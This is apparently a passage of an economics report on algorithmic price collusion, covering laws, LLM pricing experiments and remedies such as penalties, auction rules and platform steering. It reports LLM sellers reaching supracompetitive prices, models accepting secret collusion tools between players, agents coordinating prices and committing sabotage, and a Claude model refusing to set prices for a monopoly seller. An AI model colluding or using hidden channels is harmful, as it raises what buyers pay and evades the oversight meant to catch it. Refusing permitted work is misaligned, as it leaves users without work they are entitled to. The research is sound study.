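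New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only rental housing but is stricter there. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set lease terms based on rent or occupancy recommendations from software that collects and analyses rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords. This applies even if they are free to override the recommendations, and whether or not the data are confidential. A program that meets the terms of the federal RealPage settlement could still be unlawful in New York if it is trained on other landlords' old records.

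### Europe's guidelines on dominant companies

In September 2026 the European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 102, the European Union's ban on abusing a dominant market position. The guidelines do little to help the buyers in these cases because they concern conduct that shuts competitors out of a market, as the Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* explains. Shared software that raises rents harms tenants and may well help rival landlords.

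The guidelines do discuss the subject in a chapter on collective dominance, in which separate companies hold a dominant position together because they act as one. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the Commission has rarely used Article 102 against companies whose joint position rests on tacit coordination. The guidelines say that enforcement "may still be warranted in certain situations", such as when companies use algorithms. A hotel guest in Europe would more naturally challenge shared pricing software under Article 101, which covers agreements and concerted practices between companies, and would again have to show that the hotels had coordinated.

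## Language-model sellers and the rules they are given

Sellers can also automate their prices without specialised software by instructing a general-purpose language model in ordinary English. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. Unlike Q-learning programs, language models need no long training in the market, so sellers shape their behaviour mostly through instructions. An instruction restricts a model less firmly than a price grid does, because the model can still choose a forbidden price.

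### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each model received its cost, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The models could not communicate and were not told the demand curve or that their rival was a computer.

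The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first, which we will call the profit prompt, also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second, which we will call the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more.

Sellers charged more than the competitive price under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.48. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level.

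The extra sentence in the undercutting prompt changed how the models used information they already had. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, the copies answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, still above the competitive level after two years of progress in the models. They describe this as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, which is right for the median of 1.72, but the average is 70% of the way to the monopoly price.

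When the two sellers used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. Sellers as a group earn more if they all use the profit prompt, but a seller that uses it alone earns less than its rival. A platform that gave every seller the profit prompt would remove that risk, much as the output cap did for the two Cournot firms. Sellers might also end up with the same prompt by chance, since OpenAI's GPT Store lets people share ready-made assistants, including some for pricing.

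Prompt wording can also hurt an auctioneer. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 bidders compete repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should push bids up to its full value. When the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder kept 11.5% of the item's value on average. When it mentioned that higher bids win more often, each kept 0.6%.

### Four sellers and four models

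Real competitors may well use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case with four sellers in a similar market, where the competitive price is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054. Collusion should be harder with four sellers than with two. By our calculation, a seller can raise its profit from 0.201 to at most 0.355 for one period by undercutting the monopoly price, so Friedman's punishment deters undercutting only if the discount factor is at least about 0.56, compared with about 0.4 in the two-seller market.

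Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum, and used a shortened version of the profit prompt. Lee ran each of the eleven mixes 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. Profit gain uses the same scale as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. In the buyers' column, 0% is the consumer surplus under monopoly and 100% is the consumer surplus under competition. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

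| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Buyers' position | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −1% | 20 |
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 21% | 19 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 32% | 14 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −19% | 19 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 15% | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 69% | 16 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 76% | 14 |
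| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 94% | 5 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 85% | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 91% | 2 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −11% | 0 |

Sellers can earn low profits because their prices are too high. Four GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would, mostly because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and customers left. Something similar happened in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, where every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00. We calculate that only about 7% of potential buyers would buy at that price, compared with 98% at the competitive price. In their notes, the models described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

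Gemini sellers started with high prices and stopped lowering them early, although Lee describes Gemini as the model that leads prices up. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models seldom changed them. Markets with two Gemini sellers and two sellers from another provider therefore tended to settle at higher prices than other mixed markets.

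The followers earned more than the leader. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent gap gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. Gemini usually tolerated being undercut. After period 30, it followed a new undercut with a price cut in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time.

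With so little retaliation, a bigger undercut might have earned even more. We calculate that, at those average prices, a DeepSeek seller that dropped its price to about 1.51 would have earned roughly 30% more in that period. The high price seems to have survived partly because no seller tried a large enough cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reached the same conclusion about Q-learning.

DeepSeek earned the most across the six pairings, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one seller of each kind, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

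There is only weak evidence that mixing models protects buyers. The mixed markets had an average profit gain of 31% and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the single-model markets for the same models. The two-model results are also unreliable. For example, the profit gain for Gemini with GPT was 5% in the first ten runs and 65% in the next ten.

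### Do plans to avoid price wars raise prices?

Fish and colleagues suspected that their sellers kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, they rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked the model for a price again. Over about 3,000 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price.

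When the researchers deleted the notes and inserted a sentence about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. Deleting the notes might itself have changed the price, but the researchers deleted them in both tests, so the 0.077 difference between the tests must come mainly from the inserted sentences. This is good evidence that a plan to avoid price wars makes a model charge more in the next period, though it does not show how long the effect lasts.

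It is less clear how much of the original high prices this explains. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues argue that the profit prompt makes models wary of price wars even when they don't write about them. Their evidence is that the planted sentence raised prices by 0.020 under that prompt, compared with 0.058 under the undercutting prompt. A simpler explanation is that sellers with the profit prompt were already charging more and had less room to raise prices.

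The sellers' reactions to each other don't explain the prices either. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, its rival lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and by about 2 cents in the long run if the cut lasted. We calculate that two patient sellers who expected reactions of this size would charge only about 1.56. Larger cuts might have provoked harsher responses, but the researchers' regression measures an average response to the price changes that happened.

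Lee's results also make the link between worrying about price wars and charging high prices look weaker. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes and Claude in 4%, yet markets with only Claude had much higher profits. Some of DeepSeek's mentions may describe price wars that were already under way.

An instruction can also backfire. Fish and colleagues told sellers that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should weaken the threat of punishment. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the models' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. However, the instruction did not say how much better sooner was, and in theory collusion should not collapse until the discount factor falls below about 0.4.

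None of these experiments explicitly told sellers to cooperate with their rivals, so we don't know how much that would cost buyers. But a shop owner could easily write "avoid price wars" in a prompt without thinking of a cartel, and the results with the planted sentences suggest this would raise prices somewhat.

### A warning and a hidden penalty

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested whether prompt wording could also lower prices. Garra added a warning to both of Fish and colleagues' prompts that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. In a separate test, Garra left the prompts unchanged and deducted a penalty from the sellers' profits without telling them why. The sellers were copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same two-seller market, with seven runs for each combination.

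| Rule | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 |

The warning lowered prices under the profit prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price of 1.473. Under the undercutting prompt, where sellers had been charging less than the competitive price, the average price rose. With seven runs, this increase may be due to chance. A warning about "supra-competitive" prices may also make a model pay more attention to the normal price, whether it had been charging more or less than that.

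The penalty worked better. In each period, a seller lost

φ × X

from its profit, where φ is the chance of detection and X is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The chance of detection starts at 2% and climbs once prices over the last 25 periods have averaged more than a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The overcharge counts what buyers paid above the competitive price, and a tenth of it fades each period.

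Suppose both sellers hold the monopoly price. Each earns 33.7 per period before the penalty. By our calculation, φ reaches 0.66 and X is about 24.7, so each seller loses 16.3 to the penalty and keeps 17.4, less than the 22.3 it would earn by competing.

However, milder collusion is still profitable under the penalty. Two sellers who both charged about 1.65 would each keep roughly 26.9 after penalties, a fifth more than under competition. Garra's sellers charged 1.508 on average, so they did not find this opportunity, but sellers run by a more capable model might. Garra acknowledges that the penalty's settings are a reasonable guess and not the best possible ones.

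Garra also tried adding a third seller that set prices at random, which lowered prices the most. This changes the market itself, so the next section covers it with the remedies.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Asking a model whether it will collude may not reveal how it will set prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024, it replied that it would not help form a cartel, but their GPT-4 sellers had already charged supracompetitive prices in experiments. A model may also refuse to set prices when collusion is impossible, as Claude 2.1 did in two of three runs for a seller that had no competitors.

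In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with an enforced one. Their market is a Cournot game with two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The price of a product is 100 minus half its total output. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone or in pairs, with 90 runs under each rule.

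The written ban prohibited firms from coordinating output, restricting output to raise prices, or dividing the market by product. It also told them to keep maximising their own profit. Under the enforced ban, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a public list. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, and in extreme cases a suspension. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour.

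The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 according to how much the firms specialised and how concentrated sales of each product became. With no rule, 50% of runs received the worst score. That share fell only to 44% under the written ban, but to 6% under the enforced ban. The written ban lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

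Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain why enforcement should work with a simple condition. Collusion doesn't pay if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. In this market, by our calculation, each firm earns 1,444 per round by competing and 1,800 if each makes only its cheaper product, in the monopoly quantity. A fine of 35% would cost it 630, so the program would have to impose the fine in at least 56% of rounds to deter the firm. A fine of 100% would need to come in only 20% of rounds.

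The program imposed 427 fines over the 90 runs and took some action in 81 of them, so the threat alone was seldom enough. Its notices also included advice to diversify across products, which was much more specific than the written ban. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test the notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may have come from the advice.

More seriously, the score doesn't measure what buyers pay. The program fined firms for specialisation and concentration, the same two things that determine the score. A firm could therefore improve its score without lowering any prices.

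Specialising isn't always bad for buyers. The experiment builds on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite products, total output of each product is 85 units and its price is 57.5. That is below the competitive price of 63.3, so buyers would be better off when the firms divide the market this way, and a rule that broke up the arrangement could raise prices.

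The profits in the study raise the same doubt. With no rule, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about what they would earn from 28 rounds of competition. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the work by Lin and colleagues, the firms earned little more than half the competitive profit. The large excess profit reported in the paper seems to come from comparing the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from one round.

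The study is still good evidence that penalties change language models' behaviour more reliably than a written ban does. Garra's experiment supports the same conclusion. It has far fewer runs, but it is more informative about buyers because it measures prices directly.

### When sellers can talk

All the sellers discussed so far could influence each other only through prices or quantities, so any collusion among them was tacit. Sellers that can exchange messages may also make an explicit agreement, which is easier to reach and much easier to prosecute.

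Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The models had ways to communicate besides prices, and they used them to collude. In August 2026, Knudsen reported in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that an Anthropic experiment on how well AI agents cooperate had led to price coordination and sabotage.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept tools for colluding when offered them. They used two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game about harvesting apples beside a river that players must keep clean. A model could accept a private channel to one other player, or secret strategic hints for the two of them. They told the model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and there was no penalty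 for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude had also refused useful tools that were openly available to every player, so its earlier refusals did not show that it could tell fair tools from unfair ones.

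A prompt that bans collusion has the same weakness. It depends on the model recognising collusion under another name, and a vendor is unlikely to advertise a "secret and unfair" channel. A model that would refuse to join a cartel might still use a shared message board for "market stability".

Refusals did help in one respect, because a tool worked only if both players agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but usually chose Claude as its partner, and Claude declined. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. A seller whose model refuses can also block a two-seller agreement by declining to join, but it can't stop its rivals from finding more willing partners.

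Neither game is a market, so these acceptance rates don't measure how often sellers would fix prices. The instruction to win also affected some models' choices. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still accepted the private channel every time.

### What simulated markets cannot show

None of these experiments measures how a shop's use of a language model has affected what real buyers paid. The simulated buyers follow a fixed formula, and apart from Garra's random seller, no new competitor arrives when prices are high. A real shop owner who lost nine in ten customers would probably step in long before 200 periods had passed, but nobody did so when Lee's Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00.

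Lee's ranking applies to four inexpensive models that did little reasoning, and Lee expects it to go out of date. Better models might lower prices by further undercutting rivals that seldom retaliate, or raise them by finding profitable collusive prices that weaker models miss, such as the 1.65 in Garra's market.

Language models' training data may also include descriptions of these experiments. Fish and colleagues point out that the data can include academic papers and court cases on collusion, which could influence how the models set prices. The market with a competitive price of 1.473 has appeared in many papers since 2020. A model that recognised it could behave differently than in an unfamiliar one, and a high price in the simulation would then be a poor guide to what the model would charge for headphones.

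The experiments also keep each seller's prompt fixed, whereas a real seller can rewrite its prompt if profits are too low. A shop that kept losing sales to a cheaper rival might switch from the profit prompt to the undercutting prompt, which would lower prices. But if all the shops tried several prompts and kept whichever earned the most over a year, they might drift towards wording that keeps prices high, even if no one had asked for high prices.

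## Restrictions meant to prevent collusion

Shortening a list of permitted actions can also protect outsiders. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, did this in its radio spectrum auctions after it noticed bidders hiding messages in their bids. The outsiders were taxpayers, who lose money when bidders divide up the licences cheaply among themselves.

### Messages in the last three digits

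*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. All the licences were auctioned at once, in rounds, until no company wanted to raise any bid. After each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum, and each market had a number of up to three digits. A bidder could therefore put a market's number in the last three digits of a bid by adding less than $1,000 to it.

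In one case, USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the highest bid on Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. USWest had shown no recent interest in Waterloo, but in round 59 it bid $313,378 there. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than before to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest likewise bid $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets. McLeod then gave up Rochester.

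Six of the 153 bidders regularly used such tactics, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that on the two blocks of licences open to large companies, these six paid about $3.06 per resident and other bidders $4.41, after adjusting for differences between markets. Licences won through an open threat were not noticeably cheap, but this is weak evidence that the tactics were harmless, because a bidder has to carry out a threat only where rivals are still competing. Where rivals have already backed off, the price stays low and no threat appears in the data.

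The FCC stopped letting bidders type in their own amounts. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a typical menu of nine permitted bids per licence, starting at the minimum and rising in steps of about 10%. With only nine options per bid, a bidder would need at least three bids to identify one of 493 markets. Each step up the menu would also have cost USWest about $30,000 in Waterloo.

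A coarse price grid can help sellers collude because it removes small price cuts, which are the most profitable way to undercut. The FCC's menu left the equivalent move in place. Bidders already had to beat the standing bid by at least 5% to 15%, and they could still do so by choosing the lowest option. The menu removed only the amounts in between, which had been useful mainly for sending messages. (Very large steps would be harmful here too, as a large tick is for buyers, because a bidder could keep a licence that a rival valued slightly more.)

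### Retaliation without digits

The digits made threats clearer, but bidders could also threaten rivals without them. Cramton and Schwartz found that retaliating bidders won the licence they wanted in 12 of 23 episodes with coded digits and 7 of 14 without. Retaliation also continued after the FCC introduced the menu. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. T-Mobile bid for Hawaii again and, in the same round, made its only bid of the auction on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been leading for more than 50 rounds. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

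In 2008 the FCC went further and hid bidders' names until the auction was over. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, there were 38 episodes of retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in 2008. The 2008 auction also had more than twice as many bids, so we calculate that the rate fell from 2.3 to 0.5 episodes per thousand bids. Bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were outbidding, so some of the 17 episodes were probably coincidences, and some of the 38 probably were too.

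This is encouraging evidence for anonymous bidding, but it compares only two auctions, with different licences and bidders. Bajari and Yeo caution that the comparison doesn't prove the new rules reduced collusion.

### Should algorithms see rivals' prices?

MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, consider a similar remedy for pricing algorithms, a rule that would forbid firms from using competitors' prices in them. Their main concern is the effect Brown and MacKay found, in which a fast seller's automatic reactions keep a slow seller's price up. If the fast shop's program in the earlier example could not use the slow shop's price, both shops should go back to charging 7. They could still change their prices when demand or costs changed.

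MacKay and Weinstein acknowledge that a regulator would have to inspect each algorithm, and that the ban might slow price cuts in the short run. They prefer requiring all firms to set prices at the same time, perhaps once a day at 6 a.m., because that is easier to check. They concede that this could make collusion easier, and Western Australia's petrol stations, which change their prices at that hour, give some reason to worry that it would.

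The ban also has a problem unrelated to reactions, because a shop that cannot see its rival's price can easily misjudge how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. The two shops return to 7 only if each knows this number.

Each shop sells 28 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price) units. Suppose it estimates demand from its own prices and sales only. Let ρ be the average change in the rival's price when the shop's own price goes up by 1. The shop's data will then show a loss of 3 − 2ρ customers for each increase of 1, instead of the 3 it would lose by acting alone. If both shops make this mistake and each charges what it believes is the most profitable price, we calculate that they settle at

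28/(4 − 2ρ).

This gives the competitive price of 7 if the two prices move independently, 9.33 if ρ is 0.5, and the monopoly price of 14 if they move together one for one. A shared pricing program could produce the same error, but the shops here don't share anything.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows how prices come to move together. The sellers in the paper first try random prices independently. Each then repeatedly estimates demand from its own records and charges the price that looks most profitable.

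Suppose both shops start with prices around 5. Each finds that a higher price would be more profitable, so both raise their prices. In each shop's records, its own increases now coincide with its rival's, and few customers leave. Each therefore concludes that it can charge even more.

The same error can stop prices from falling. Two shops that start at 9 both find that they should charge less, but they attract few new customers when they cut prices together, so they stop cutting too early. Baek and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for sellers whose random prices have the same average and vary very little. If that average is below the competitive price, prices eventually reach the monopoly level. If it is between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices stay where they started.

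With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level. The proofs assume identical sellers and a straight-line demand curve, but prices also rose in simulations based on Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of demand for rental flats, applied to Greater Boston. These simulations treat observed rents as the competitive level, so they show what could happen in such a market but can't show whether Boston's rents are already too high.

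### The value of continuing to experiment

Baek and colleagues' sellers experiment only at the start. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that keep adding small random changes to their prices. They call a seller oblivious if it ignores rivals' prices when estimating demand, and informed if it includes them.

If oblivious sellers experiment less and less over time, their prices can settle almost anywhere. Wu and Zeevi show three simulated runs with identical settings, in a market where we calculate a competitive price of 1.56 and a monopoly price of 2.08. After 10,000 periods, one run ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. If the sellers never cut back on their experiments, prices approach the competitive level because independent random changes bring ρ close to zero, but the sellers keep losing some revenue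 to the experiments.

Informed sellers avoid this cost, and in Wu and Zeevi's model they earn more than oblivious ones whatever their rivals do. Every seller would therefore choose to be informed, and prices would become competitive. Wu and Zeevi find that sellers can't reliably collude by ignoring each other's prices, since any one seller gains by looking at them. Other researchers had suggested that sellers might profit as a group by ignoring those prices.

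A ban on using rivals' prices would take that choice away by forcing every seller to be oblivious. Buyers would then depend on sellers continuing to run costly experiments. This seems a serious objection to a complete ban, but a weaker one to a narrower rule, because Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers use rivals' prices to estimate demand and never to threaten or automatically match anyone. A regulator could in principle allow estimation and forbid automatic responses, but the same line of code might do both, which would make the inspections that worried MacKay and Weinstein even harder.

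### Programs with little or no memory

A regulator could also limit what programs remember. Banchio and Mantegazza suspect that programs able to remember past play would collude much more, and Calvano and colleagues' programs came close to competing when they had no memory. But some limits on memory don't lower prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs stopped colluding when they met new partners. The researchers also tried letting each program see only its own last price, which cut the number of states from 400 to 20 on their grid of 20 prices. In markets with higher costs, the programs still learned to earn high profits, and they now kept earning them with new partners. A price floor can't explain this, because many of the available prices in those markets were below the competitive price.

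Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion and conclude that regulators should watch for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms. The robustness is less surprising than it sounds, because once learning stops, a program whose only input is its own last price repeats the same price or cycle of prices whatever its rival does. Pairing it with a different rival can therefore hardly affect its pricing.

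For the same reason, such a program cannot punish anyone, so a new seller could undercut it indefinitely without provoking a response. The restriction therefore removed the threats, but prices stayed high, at least until someone noticed that they were easy to undercut.

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2026) study two Q-learning programs with no memory in markets where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They prove that if the programs keep exploring at a low constant rate, the market eventually stays at the competitive price almost all the time. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

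The delay comes from how Q-learning values experiments. Suppose a program earns 5 per round at a high price and has a discount factor of 0.95, so its estimate for that price is 100. It then tries a very low price and earns 1. The update adds 0.95 × 100 for future rounds, on the assumption that the program returns to the high price. The low price therefore gets a value of 96, only 4% lower, even though it earns a fifth as much. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two values would be 10 and 6, which are much easier to tell apart.

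These inflated estimates interrupt price wars. A program drops to one of the low prices and wins all the customers, but earns less than estimated and raises its price again. Its rival does the same, and the undercutting starts again from a higher price. Each attempt corrects some of the estimates, but new random trials inflate them again.

Xu and Zhao found that prices became competitive in a manageable time if at least one program was not allowed to explore unprofitable prices. Unlike a general limit on random trials, this restriction removes only the misleading trials and keeps the ones that can reveal a profitable undercut. It would be hard to turn into a regulation because someone has to know in advance which prices are unprofitable. Their other remedy, updating the estimates for every price at once, is consistent with Asker and colleagues' findings.

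### Sending buyers to the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can change how much sellers gain from cutting prices without restricting their pricing programs. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller to more buyers if it cuts its price. The simpler rule, called price-directed prominence, favours sellers with lower current prices. A dynamic version also takes past prices into account.

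The table gives our calculations for the standard simulated duopoly when the platform shows buyers only the cheaper product, or picks one at random if the prices are equal.

| | Price | Consumer surplus per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both shown, sellers compete | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Both shown, sellers charge the monopoly price | 1.93 | 0.33 |
| Cheaper one shown, sellers compete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheaper one shown, sellers collude fully | 1.80 | 0.29 |

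If the rule gets the sellers to compete, buyers do better than under ordinary competition, even though they see only one product. If the sellers collude anyway, the price is lower than before but buyers are slightly worse off, because some would have preferred the product that the platform hides. The rule also does little to deter patient sellers, because it raises the discount factor needed for collusion only from about 0.4 to 0.5, and the programs in these simulations typically use 0.95.

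This fits what the researchers found when they tested the rules on pricing algorithms. In the working-paper version, Rhodes, Johnson and Wildenbeest (2020) report that the simplest steering may not be enough when the algorithms give heavy weight to future profits. The published paper finds that the gains may require rules that use past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stop the algorithms from taking turns serving the buyers and sharing the profit.

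A crude rule of our own shows how this can work even on infinitely patient sellers. As before, two sellers have no costs and face a buyer who will pay up to 10. The platform shows one seller at a time and replaces it only if its rival is cheaper by more than 6.

A seller that has the place can always keep it by charging 6, since its rival would need a price below zero to take it. If it charges 10 instead, the rival can take the place by charging just under 4 and then charge 6 in every later round. Each patient seller will therefore insist on at least 6 a round, but a cartel has only 10 a round to divide between them, so the price cannot stay at 10.

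The protection that breaks up the cartel also lets the favoured seller charge 6, whereas ordinary competition would have pushed the price almost to zero. A platform should therefore find out whether its sellers are colluding before it adopts anything like this. It also has to consider its own profit, and Rhodes and colleagues find that steering that helps buyers can raise that too, depending on how the platform makes its money.

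The unequal treatment is interesting because Oesterle and Sharon rule it out on grounds of fairness. Here it protects the buyers.

### Borrowing from the law on human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the measures governments use against human cartels and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The table compares the paper's five categories by how much each has been tested, including in experiments covered earlier.

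| Measure | Version for AI agents | Evidence on collusion among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Penalties in the agent's reward, limits on its access | Several simulations, mostly favourable |
| Leniency | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to break ranks | A detailed proposal |
| Monitoring | Activity logs, statistical screens, random audits | Mostly evidence from human cartels |
| Market design | Less information, anonymity, more varied agents | Simulations and real auctions, with mixed results |
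| Governance | Documentation, outside oversight, staged release, shutdown | Largely untested |

Sanctions have the best support. Garra and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried penalties on language models. Idowu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms, and a platform incurred a penalty when it charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. However, if that average includes the colluding platforms' current prices, platforms that raise their prices by the same amount would escape the penalty.

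Under Banerjee's clever leniency proposal, a platform would promise to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others punished it by cutting theirs. This promise raises the punishment profit P in the repeated-game condition. If P reaches the collusive profit C, sellers cannot sustain collusion however patient they are, and the platform should never have to pay. However, sellers might stage price wars to collect the money, a risk that Idowu and colleagues recognise.

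Idowu and colleagues also point out that agents may collude without having any internal representation of doing so. For example, each of Baek and colleagues' sellers misjudges its own demand, so it has no plan to collude that it could disclose, and a monitor that searched its messages for one would find nothing. A penalty based on prices would still affect the seller.

The recommendations on information look the weakest. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents delayed or aggregated data about one another so that they can't check whether a rival is keeping to a collusive price. That makes sense if punishment keeps prices high. But Conjeaud and colleagues' programs, which received only averages and updated at random times, stopped punishing rivals and still didn't price competitively. Oblivious sellers can also reach high prices with no data on their rivals. Hiding names worked better in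 the spectrum auctions, perhaps because bidders still saw the standing bid on every licence and knew exactly how much they had to bid to win.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend adding new and different agents, citing work by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of language models colluded less. Lee's experiment supports this only weakly. Garra's randomly priced third seller, which lowered prices the most, is a more direct test, though some of that drop may come just from having another competitor. By our calculation, a third seller with an equally good product would lower the competitive price in that market from 1.47 to 1.37. A platform that wanted a permanently random seller would also have to find someone willing to run one, since a business would usually earn more by choosing its prices freely.

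## Telling useful coordination from a cartel

Before choosing a remedy, a designer has to decide which restrictions and which behaviour are harmful by adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected. The quantity cap in the Cournot game looked good only because the sum left out the buyers.

### The Cournot game with buyers counted

If the two firms make Q units in total, consumer surplus is Q²/2 and joint profit is Q × (108 − Q). Total surplus is therefore

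108Q − Q²/2.

This is highest at Q = 108, where the price equals the unit cost of 12. A rule that treats both firms alike can reach this output by requiring each to make at least 54 units. A firm whose rival makes 54 would prefer to make only 27, so it makes the least that the rule allows. The table gives our calculations for this rule and three alternatives.

| Rule for each firm | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
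|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 27 units | 66 | 2,916 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| No rule | 48 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| At least 50 units | 20 | 800 | 5,000 | 5,800 |
| At least 54 units | 12 | 0 | 5,832 | 5,832 |

The cap is now the worst of the four rules, although the firms and the demand for their product are the same as before.

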